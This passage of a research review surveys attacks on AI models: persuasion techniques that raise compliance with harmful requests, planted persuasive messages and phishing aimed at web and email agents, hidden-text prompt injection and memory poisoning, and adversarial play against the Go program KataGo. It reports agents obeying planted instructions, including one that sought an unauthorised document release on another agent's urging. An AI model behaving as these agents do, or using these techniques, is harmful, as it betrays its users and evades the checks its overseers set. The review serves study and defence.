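The researchers picked drugs for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This is sensible for detecting an effect, but it means that the average increase of 16 points doesn't describe dangerous requests in general. The figures also seem to include partial compliance, where a model gave some of the chemistry but left out key quantities. Another model graded the replies, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two people. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports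 that the human check covered 70 conversations and that all the requests were in English.

The figure for commitment needs the most care because the two versions of the conversation differed in more than persuasive wording. In the commitment version, the model answered a milder request before receiving the real one, so the conversation already contained an example of the model complying. The control went straight to the real request. The average for the other six principles still rises from about 34% to 46%, but this 12-point increase is smaller than the increase with commitment included.

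An earlier study by the same team found a much larger effect on an older model, GPT-4o mini. Persuasion raised its compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. That model did not reason before answering, and some requests in the earlier study were milder, such as asking it to insult the user, so the difference between the results doesn't measure progress alone. But newer models sometimes detect the technique. Meincke and colleagues saw one model write in its reasoning that the user was trying to flatter it. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when this happens, and that they had to hide a false deadline among dull details so that the model wouldn't treat it as suspicious.

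### Where might the susceptibility come from?

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on language models, but their best explanation has two parts. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours, keep to their commitments and go easier on their own group. A model that learns to continue such text also learns which responses usually follow which social cues. Developers then train the model further on feedback from people, who reward answers that seem polite, helpful and cooperative. This may also reward giving in to pressure.

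There is some independent evidence for the first part. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated where human-like biases in judgement come from. One such bias is anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. They trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, using three random seeds each time, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models that started from the same pretrained model had more similar scores than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

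These were small models, and anchoring is not the same as giving in to a request. The experiment also swapped sets of instructions and answers, so it is weak evidence about training on human feedback. The video tests offer a hint about the second part of the explanation. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* reports that when users made false claims about a video, one model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, rejected them only about a quarter of the time. Base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, were consistently less likely to go along with the user. So models may learn the social patterns from text and become more inclined to act on them later, though no one has yet traced both steps for persuasion.

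### Agents that read web pages

An agent that gives in to persuasion may take actions, whereas a chatbot only produces text. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Korgul, Yang and colleagues planted persuasive messages on copies of six popular websites. They gave agents ordinary tasks on these sites, such as finding the details of a calendar event. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link to another site. The click may be harmless by itself, but it lets the other site's owner control what the agent reads next.

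The benchmark combines 18 tasks with 35 message templates, which gives 630 attacks on each agent. Across six agents, 948 of 3,780 attacks (25%) succeeded. The last column of the table averages the paper's transfer figures for each agent.

| Agent's model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Average share of those that also worked on another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% | 82.5% |
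| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% | 39.1% |

Korgul and colleagues conclude that attackers could develop their attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. This strategy makes sense for an attacker, since about 71 of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 (89%) also worked on DeepSeek-R1. The same attacks make up only 26% of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek-R1 fell for so many others.

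If success on one agent were unrelated to success on the other, about 43% of the 80 attacks, or 35, would also have worked on DeepSeek-R1. Twice that many did, so the two agents share weaknesses.

Each attack combined a task, a place on the page, a button or link, and a message. Any of these could make it work on several agents, so the agents need not share a weakness for persuasion. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes against GPT-5. In a comparison of 35 pairs of attacks on one email task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked the button 46% of the time and the link 6% of the time.

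Every message template combined one of the seven persuasion principles with one of five methods aimed at language models, such as invented reasoning steps, strings of odd tokens or an order to ignore earlier instructions. Templates using social proof succeeded in 172 of 540 attempts and those using unity in 99 of 540. Among the machine-specific methods, the odd tokens succeeded in 232 of 756 attempts and the order to ignore instructions in 110 of 756. These results can be used to rank the principles against each other, and the methods against each other, within this set of messages. They don't show whether persuasion matters more than the machine-specific methods, because no attack used only one of the two and none left out both.

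In a small test on two tasks, tailoring the message to the task made attacks succeed much more often. Tailoring changed at most a fifth of the message, replacing a general phrase about viewing the content with one that mentioned, for example, the event the agent was looking for. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on the calendar task and from 14 to 35 out of 210 on a food-delivery task. The paper calls these its two most vulnerable tasks, which is hard to reconcile with initial success rates of 3% and 7%, far below the average of 25%. Tailoring may help most where the original message fits the task badly. It didn't help in every case, since the tailored messages worked slightly less often than the originals on DeepSeek-R1 in the food-delivery task.

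### How far do persuasive attacks carry?

Two public competitions in which people wrote attacks by hand found a similar pattern of transfer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks which beat robust models usually worked on less robust ones, and models from the same company tended to have the same weaknesses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. But the organisers published 95 attacks that beat a Qwen model and worked on none of the closed models. They warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may make transfer look easier than it is.

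The software around a model also affects whether an attack works. *INFUSE* (2026) took attacks that had succeeded against a simple coding agent and replayed them in two other agent programs, Claude Code and Codex CLI, without changing the model, the task or the attack. Only 102 of 456 still worked. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since an attack that succeeds once can fail on a second attempt. Korgul and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a planted link in one run and dismissed it as a distraction in another with the same setup.

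A persuasive message changes the input that all models share, so under the transfer proof a message that works on one model can also work on others, but isn't guaranteed to. In practice, success seems to depend on the wording, the model, its software and how the message fits the task.

### Phishing emails

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) came closer to testing persuasion by itself. They gave email agents phishing messages that asked for passwords or other secrets. They excluded fake system messages and orders to ignore instructions, which left only the kind of email that might fool an office worker.

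The first test used existing emails from public collections, several of which date from around 2005 to 2008. All six agents caught every phishing email and complied with none. Because these collections are old and public, the models may have seen some of the emails in training.

The researchers then adapted the attack to each agent. One model wrote emails from a set of instructions, the agent dealt with them, and another model revised the instructions in light of the results. A judge rejected any version that produced unrealistic emails. After up to 25 rounds, the best instructions for each agent gave these results:

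| Agent's model | Phishing emails caught | Phishing requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Grok-4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |

An agent counted as catching an email if it reported, archived or ignored it, or tried to unsubscribe. It counted as obeying if it chose to click a link or provide information, or if it drafted an unsafe reply, though no agent sent anything.

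Each percentage comes from only 11 or 12 phishing emails, so 83% means 10 out of 12. The figures in the table also match the scores the researchers used to choose the best round. Picking the best of many small batches favours lucky ones, so a fresh batch would probably have done somewhat worse. A score of 0% is also uncertain, because an agent that obeyed 22% of such emails would still have about a 5% chance of obeying none out of 12. The evidence for Claude Sonnet 5 is stronger, because it also caught every email adapted to the other five agents, around 70 emails in all. Gemini 3.5 Flash missed up to 36% of the emails adapted to other agents and obeyed up to 18%.

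The differences between agents are too large for small batches to explain. They also appeared among nine other agents, which received emails from a single set of instructions. Four of the nine caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and obeyed more than 45%. The other five caught at least 10 out of 11, and only one obeyed any.

Some of the agents that resisted phishing also mistook harmless emails for attacks. GPT-5.6 obeyed none of the 11 phishing emails in this test, but it reported 5 of the 9 harmless ones as phishing, as did Grok 4.6. Experienced magicians made a similar mistake when they watched a real coin transfer and suspected a trick. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed one phishing email but reported only one harmless one.

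### What made the emails work?

Tan and colleagues looked for the principles of persuasion in 180 evaluations of adapted emails and measured each principle's association with failure, using a coefficient that is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. Commitment, here meaning that the email presented the request as part of work already under way, had the strongest association with missed phishing, at 0.24. Its association with obeying the request was 0.14, just short of statistical significance if the evaluations are independent. Urgency was associated with fewer failures on both measures, and authority with fewer missed phishing emails.

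These correlations are weak and the emails differed in many other ways, so a small experiment gives better evidence. The researchers wrote instructions based on the correlations and tested the resulting emails on two agents, again with about a dozen phishing emails per batch. GPT-5.4 caught 25% of them. When the researchers removed the references to existing work, it caught 58%, and when they used authority and urgency instead, it caught all of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 67%, 92% and 100%, respectively. Neither agent obeyed any of the emails that used authority and urgency.

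One likely reason is that models have been trained on a great deal of phishing advice about distrusting urgent demands from supposed bosses and officials. A colleague's request for the last item on a shared checklist looks like ordinary work, much as a good French drop looks like an ordinary pass.

### People and agents on the same web pages

None of these experiments tested the same attack on people, so they can't show whether models are easier or harder to mislead than people are. Studies of "dark patterns", website designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, have made that comparison, with conflicting results.

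*DECEPTICON* (2025) tested dark patterns on 200 people and a range of web agents. The designs steered people in 31% of cases on purpose-built pages and 33% on pages taken from real sites, but steered agents in more than 70% of cases on both. *SusBench* (2025) found almost no difference between people and agents. Its 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and five agents avoided 62.4% to 68.3%.

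About a third of the designs worked on people in each study, but the results for agents differ. The studies used different designs, sites and agent software, so neither agent figure measures how gullible AI is in general. Even where people and agents were fooled at equal rates, they may have fallen for different designs. *DECEPTICON* also found that dark patterns worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more. But Meincke and colleagues think reasoning makes models somewhat harder to persuade, so more capable models may not become safer against every kind of manipulation.

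### Does a shared weakness mean a shared mechanism?

The studies of drug requests, planted web messages and phishing emails all show that ordinary language can change what models from different companies do, without any access to their parameters. They also show that some models are much easier to influence than others. Appeals to commitment or consistency ranked first or close to first in all three studies, as they might in a study of people.

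But "commitment" meant something different each time. In the drug study, the model had already answered a milder request. On the web pages, the agent read a false message saying it had clicked there before. In the emails, a stranger pretended to be continuing a shared piece of work. Commitment is usually thought to influence people because they want to act consistently with what they have already done, but this explanation fits only the drug study well. Even there, the model might simply have been continuing the pattern of a conversation in which it had been answering questions. The emails may have worked simply because they looked normal.

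Boots (2026) tried to isolate the effect of appealing to an earlier agreement in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*. A small model, Qwen3-4B, agreed to help prepare a document. Another agent then proposed releasing it, which the user had not approved. The two versions in each of 60 matched pairs had the same history and proposal, but only one cited the earlier agreement as a reason to go ahead. The model requested the unauthorised release 43.3% of the time without the appeal and 96.7% with it.

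The comparison is tighter than in the larger studies, but the control was not quite neutral. In Boots's example, the control message asked the model to consider the proposal on its merits, which might have encouraged caution. When there was no earlier agreement, the model requested the release in all 60 cases. One reading is that the agreement made the model more careful by spelling out the limits of the job, and the appeal undid that effect. This would be quite unlike a person who goes further because of a promise. The no-agreement version differed in other ways too, so the experiment can't show whether this reading is right, and Boots cautions against inferring human psychology from any of these results.

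Appeals to authority had less consistent effects. They raised compliance by 10 points in the drug study, yet seemed to make phishing emails easier to catch. Boots found no effect, but the test could not have shown an increase in unauthorised requests because the model was already making them every time. Korgul and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 3.7 obeying an official-looking notice and then, on a related task, reporting a friendly message as suspicious. If models had simply inherited human responses to authority, these results might agree more, although people's responses also depend greatly on how an appeal is worded.

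*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests scams on personal agents that can spend money. A model impersonated relatives, colleagues and officials in long conversations with the agents. In Chinese, the scams succeeded between 16.9% and 84.3% of the time across 11 models. Adding prompt injection to the same scams raised their success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 68.8%, but lowered it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the injected orders made the model more cautious. GPT-5.4 was more than twice as vulnerable in English as in Chinese, while Gemini 3.1 was less vulnerable in English.

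He and colleagues conclude that resisting social manipulation and resisting injected orders are independent abilities. That is a strong claim to base on 11 models, but the two abilities clearly don't always go together. This counts against a single mechanism behind all attacks that use words. It is weaker evidence on whether models and people share a mechanism for persuasion, since people's susceptibility could also vary with language and culture, and a clumsy addition can spoil a scam aimed at a person too.

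A model can give the same answer as a person for a different reason. After the badly performed coin throw, the network placed the coin in the fist, as a spectator would after a good throw, but it did so because it couldn't recognise a coin from the side. To tell whether a model's behaviour reflects a human motive or a pattern learned from text, researchers need cases where the two predict different behaviour. Meincke and Shapiro described one to Dolan: telling a model that a survey of people recommended something made it more likely to do it, but a survey of AIs had no effect. If models followed the example of their own kind, the survey of AIs should have worked at least as well, whereas only the survey of people should work if models reproduce how people in their training text respond to other people. The result favours the explanation from text, though Dolan's interview gives no figures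 for the comparison.

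## Which attacks fit neither description?

An attack is semantic if it works through what its content means to the target, and imperceptible if a human bystander would not notice it. An attack can have either property, both or neither. A French drop works through meaning and happens in front of the audience, while the perturbation in the panda photograph is invisible and means nothing to a person, so these two examples can make the properties look like opposites.

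| | A person would notice it | A person would not notice it |
|---|---|---|
| **Works through meaning** | A plausible request in an email | A paragraph on a web page that only the model reads |
| **Does not work through meaning** | A string of unrelated word fragments added to a request | The perturbation in the panda photograph |

The boundary between the rows isn't sharp. If Ilyas and his co-authors are right about non-robust features, the panda perturbation may have contained features the network had learned to use for classification. Perturbations that carry visible details of another picture are even closer to the top row.

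### Text that only the model reads

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An AI assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. A paragraph near the bottom, sized and positioned so that human visitors can't see it, names a certain company as the official provider of emergency bookings. The software that extracts the page's text doesn't separate hidden from visible text, so the assistant stores the claim as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that company.

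Forcepoint invented this example, but attackers have also used hidden text in real incidents. The user doesn't perceive the attack, which works on the model through the meaning of the text. To mislead the model, the wording has to resemble something a travel page might contain, while the hiding only has to keep the user from checking. The model would receive exactly the same words if the paragraph were in ordinary type. The attacker therefore hides nothing from the target, whereas a magician hides the coin from the same people whose assumptions the gesture exploits.

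TechRadar also describes MINJA, a 2025 attack that plants false memories through ordinary queries, without hidden text. It succeeded more than 70% of the time on three models, although a later paper pointed out that the test conditions were idealised.

### A label in plain sight

In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP had learned from captioned pictures, and a word legible in a picture often appears in its caption too, so reading the word was usually a good way to choose a description.

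Anyone can see the label on the apple, and an attacker can write it with a pen without knowing the model's parameters. The attack is semantic, since the model has to be able to read the word, but it doesn't persuade the model the way a phishing email might persuade a person. People aren't fooled because they know that a label can be wrong. CLIP also had to choose one description from a list, whereas a model that answers in sentences can describe an apple with a note on it.

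Self-driving cars face a similar problem without any attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the cars must cope with pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them.

### Gibberish, noise and codes

Optimisation produces strings of text fragments that are visible and, as far as anyone can tell, meaningless. In *Position*, a paper on the state of research into attacks on language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) contrast these strings with the role play, long conversations and social engineering that people use. They report that people still found worse failures than automated attacks did.

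Some attackers lose very little if their attack is visible. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so there may be no bystander unless the company monitors conversations. In a prompt injection, the user might see the injected string but could easily mistake it for a formatting error.

Attacks that use sound can be a mixed case. Gilmer and colleagues describe noises that people hear but can't understand, and that voice assistants interpret as commands. Later researchers got speech-recognition software to mishear recordings that were 99% similar to the originals. It isn't obvious which method is better for an attacker, because a short burst of noise might worry people in a busy room no more than a slightly altered recording would.

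Encoded text is similar, since it looks like nonsense to a person but means something to a model that can decode it. Such disguises no longer seem to work well on their own. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts with disguised text succeeded. One-shot persuasion succeeded 0.42% of the time against Claude Fable 5, but 7.63% of the time against the later Fable 5.1.

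### The ring that beat KataGo

The clearest example of an attack that resembles neither a perturbation nor an ordinary deception comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

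Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, so judging whether a group is safe depends partly on counting them.

The attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect the network's parameters. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched ahead very little or not at all, and a hard-coded rule about passing stopped it.

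The second version, which took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, found a more serious weakness. It places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround them, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. Then it surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring at many points but doesn't. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

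KataGo chooses moves by exploring possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it explores. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

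### What did KataGo get wrong?

KataGo's creator, David Wu, thinks the network learned a way of counting liberties that fails on rings. His description, in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, is roughly that the network starts somewhere on a group and follows the stones in every direction, adding up liberties until it reaches the ends. A large ring has no ends, so the count keeps going around. If a ring has four liberties, the network might count eight, then twelve, and treat a group in serious danger as safe.

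The shortcut gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs strong human players*, an online discussion, Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly correct. Wu edited many of the misjudged positions and found that breaking the ring removed the error, even when the small group inside was still surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring matters, but it doesn't show that the error comes from counting.

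Wu also suspected that the type of network contributed to the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours at each layer. This makes it hard to keep track of which liberties have already been counted. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by training a Go program that used a vision transformer, a type of network without that restriction. Ring attacks beat it as well, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. The rarity of large rings in training games remains a plausible explanation.

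### From one program to another, and to people

Without further training, the attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But one of the researchers calculated in the same online discussion that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the top 250 players. The attacker loses to weak amateurs, so it could hardly have won that often without exploiting a flaw, and its wins did come from the ring.

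People used the strategy against other Go programs more successfully than the attacking program did. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. The expert beat Leela Zero as well, and other players have since used the strategy against several programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable.

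An experienced player commenting on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* gave a convincing reason for the difference. The programs misjudge the same final positions, but they choose differently among moves that look about equally good. The attacker had memorised sequences that relied on the moves KataGo usually chooses, so another program could block the attack by accident. Human players who learned the strategy tended to leave their opponents fewer ways out.

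In the two-by-two table, the ring belongs with the plausible email. The moves are visible, and they work because of what the position means to KataGo: a safe group and a won game. Like a French drop, the attack exploits an assumption that is almost always right, and a human can learn to perform it. But people don't share this assumption. Unlike a bystander at a magic show, someone watching the game could see the danger and would wonder why KataGo didn't respond. The table doesn't capture this difference, which matters to a defender because a human supervisor can catch a mistake only if they wouldn't make it too.

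### What retraining achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions of KataGo and a version they had put through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
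|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original ring attacker | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring attacker, trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring attacker, trained further again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
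| After nine rounds | New ring attacker | 512 | 81% |

The rows use different amounts of search, and more search generally helps KataGo, so the percentages don't form a trend. They show that each version could beat the attacks it had trained on and still lose to a new one. The new ring attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the version it beat. Retraining still helped, because ring attacks on the newer versions took more effort and succeeded less often when KataGo searched deeply.

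Tseng and his co-authors note that human players see little difference between rings and find them about equally easy to handle. KataGo apparently learned particular cases instead. Its developer, commenting on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, explained that ring positions vary enormously in size, what the ring encloses and how many liberties each group has. Ordinary training games rarely contain them, and what the network knows about other fights doesn't seem to carry over to them.

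In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer found that changing the rule didn't change the network's predictions in these positions. The rule almost never affects the result of a game, so ignoring it is another habit that usually works but fails against an attacker who looks for the exceptions.

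### Was the small-perturbation rule a mistake?

Ring attacks, hidden paragraphs and labels on apples all fall outside the problem that most early researchers worked on. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers that proposed defences and found well over fifty in which the attacker could make only a small, bounded change to an ordinary input. They asked which real attackers face such a limit, and sorted attackers by what each one needs from an input.

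| What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the input from the original | No compelling example |
| The original content survives | A pirated boxing match that gets past a copyright filter and is still watchable |
| The input doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alerting the guards |
| The input delivers some content or function | Spam, or malware that still runs |
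| Nothing in particular | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" acknowledges that many attackers would like to go unnoticed, but an attacker who can't do so with an invisible change can try a visible one. Its best-known example is about stop signs. Many papers warned that subtle changes to a sign could make a self-driving car miss it, but an attacker can also put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also blows signs over, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs even when there is no attacker.

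They also tested whether resistance to small changes carries over to other changes, using a defence by Mądry and colleagues for handwritten digits that nobody had broken under the usual rules. When they altered only the background of each picture and left the digit legible, the classifier got every picture wrong. When they instead drew a line across the picture at a random angle, they typically needed only six tries to cause an error.

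Many such defences also cause more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Gilmer and his co-authors reproduce a comparison in which one defended classifier was better than an undefended one only if attackers using small perturbations were present at least 7.1% of the time.

According to the paper, the rule began as a convenience. Goodfellow, one of its co-authors, had intended small perturbations as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate. A small enough change leaves the correct label the same, so a computer can mark millions of altered pictures without a person labeling them. The hope was that a solution would also work on harder problems, but by 2018 the best solutions mostly worked only on the toy problem.

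In the paper, Goodfellow's co-authors argued that a classifier with more errors overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed, arguing that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Perturbed pictures that fool a classifier are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, but an attacker who has the gradient can find one in a single step.

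### The case for a precise limit

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), again co-authored by Goodfellow, defended the rule. It agreed that the rule is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats well, but argued that it makes claims testable. One successful attack within the limit is enough to refute the claim that a defence withstands any change of up to 8/255 per pixel, whereas nobody can refute the claim that a classifier is "secure" without knowing which attacks that covers.

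They also argued that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, likewise calls resistance to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker with more freedom can still choose to make a small change. This reasoning holds if the attackers are otherwise equally capable, but often they aren't. The test usually lets the attacker inspect the model and control exact pixel values, and a real attacker may be unable to do either. A classifier can therefore fail the test and still be hard to attack in practice.

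The argument about measurement is stronger. *Auto-ART* (2026) used ten classifiers from the RobustBench ranking whose accuracy under the same 8/255 limit ranged from 43.21% to 70.69%. Anyone can check these figures, and they are comparable across the classifiers.

Attacks on language models have no comparable scale. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) observes that researchers haven't agreed on how to define the difficulty of breaking such a model. Rando and colleagues explain why a distance limit doesn't fit jailbreaks. An attack on an image classifier has to stay close to the original image because changing the picture too much could change the right label. Developers want a language model to withhold bomb-making instructions whatever the user types, so a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to any original prompt.

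The lack of a limit also makes failed attacks harder to interpret. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that researchers used on image defences. They removed the limit, and if the attack still failed, something was wrong with the test. The check doesn't work on language models, because automated attacks often fail even with no limit, while people succeed by hand. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak.

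The two sides disagree less than their papers might suggest. Gilmer and his co-authors accept small perturbations as a subject for basic research, but object to presenting them as a security threat without a realistic attacker. Rando and his co-authors want papers to state whether their purpose is basic research or security. On security, Gilmer's side has the better case, since the Go programs and the digit classifier both failed against visible changes that their defences hadn't covered. But without a precise limit on what an attacker may do, researchers have trouble telling whether a new defence is better than an old one.

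Rando and colleagues mention that researchers could set artificial limits for language models too, for example by allowing an attacker to add only a prefix of fixed length. This would make results comparable again, but a model that did well on such a test could still follow an attacker's instructions in a politely worded email.

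## Which kind of attack is used against deployed AI systems?

A politely worded email is also the main example in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026). In the company's experience, the most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. OpenAI adds that models have become less vulnerable to simple planted orders as they have improved.

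Public reports from 2025 and 2026 support part of this. The attacks they describe mostly rely on the meaning of their words, and none involves a criminal using an optimised perturbation against an agent. But much of the attacks' wording is crude, and gaps in the reports could hide a perturbation more easily than an attack by email.

### A routine email

OpenAI's example is an email that looks like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It lists several ordinary office tasks, one of which involves an employee's name and address. The email tells the reader's AI assistant that it has permission to collect these details and asks it to submit them to a supposed compliance system. External security researchers reported the attack to OpenAI in 2025. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to go through the day's emails and check every source that might have information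 about a process for new employees.

An email about employee records looks relevant to that request, which probably helped the attack. The 50% figure comes from one email paired with one convenient request, so we can't infer from it how often such attacks work in general.

The example appears to be ShadowLeak, an attack that the security company Radware developed against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Hackread's *ShadowLeak Exploit Exposed Gmail Data Through ChatGPT Agent* describes a message with the same restructuring theme and the same claim of full authorisation. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a simple version worked roughly half the time, and adding urgency improved the results considerably. (In *AgentPhishing*, by contrast, urgency was associated with fewer failures.)

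ShadowLeak also hid its instructions from the user in tiny or white text. Like the hidden paragraph on the travel page, they were persuasive to the agent and nearly invisible to the person. The attack shows that persuasion can work on a product in use, but it is weak evidence of what criminals do because researchers built it.

### What the claim leaves open

OpenAI gives no counts and doesn't explain how it judged effectiveness. It also compares persuasive messages only with blunt orders, and both work through meaning, so its claim isn't direct evidence of whether attackers use perturbations.

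OpenAI writes that most attacks it sees on ChatGPT try to make the assistant pass secrets from a conversation to a third party, and that most of the ones it knows about fail because the model refuses. This experience includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Refused attacks are easy to record, but a successful attack might never be noticed, especially if it used a perturbed picture and left no suspicious text behind.

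The most effective attacks may also be rare. To find out what is common, researchers have searched the web.

### What people plant on web pages

The largest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and added pages from two other sources. They checked the matches and confirmed 15,387 injections. About one in 124,000 Common Crawl addresses had at least one.

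About 99% of the injections were direct instructions to the model to drop its task and do something else, and 43% used jailbreak-style language. At least 87% were invisible to a human visitor. Site owners had planted 78% of the injections, so many of the people responsible weren't attackers in the usual sense. Common aims included corrupting the output of automated visitors, identifying them, or forbidding them to reuse personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 injections were meant to extract secrets.

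The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, each in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), and closed models did so in 5 of 800. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, for pages reduced to plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Some of the lower rates overstate the models' resistance. About a quarter of the runs using the website's raw response ended in an error because the input was too long.

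Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. Most of the injections it found were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, attempts at promotion or attempts to keep agents out. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were mostly crude experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the data-theft methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google doesn't say how many there were.

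Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, seems to disagree. In March 2026 it described the prompts it had seen in real use as primarily social engineering. But much of the disagreement is about labels. Unit 42's examples include telling a model that it is in "god mode" or "developer mode", which would not persuade a person of anything and which other researchers might call a jailbreak. Other examples are closer to ordinary fraud, such as presenting an instruction as a security update or a compliance task.

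The search methods also affect the results. OpenAI's example doesn't tell the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions, so a search for phrases that do could easily miss it, even on a public page. Such a search could also miss an optimised string of word fragments. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss implicit, disguised and non-English injections. Blunt orders are clearly common, but we don't know how common they are compared with subtler attacks.

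### Reported cases

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page that advertised military glasses at a fake discount. The page contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review ads, including hidden text saying that a compliance team had already validated the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad checker.

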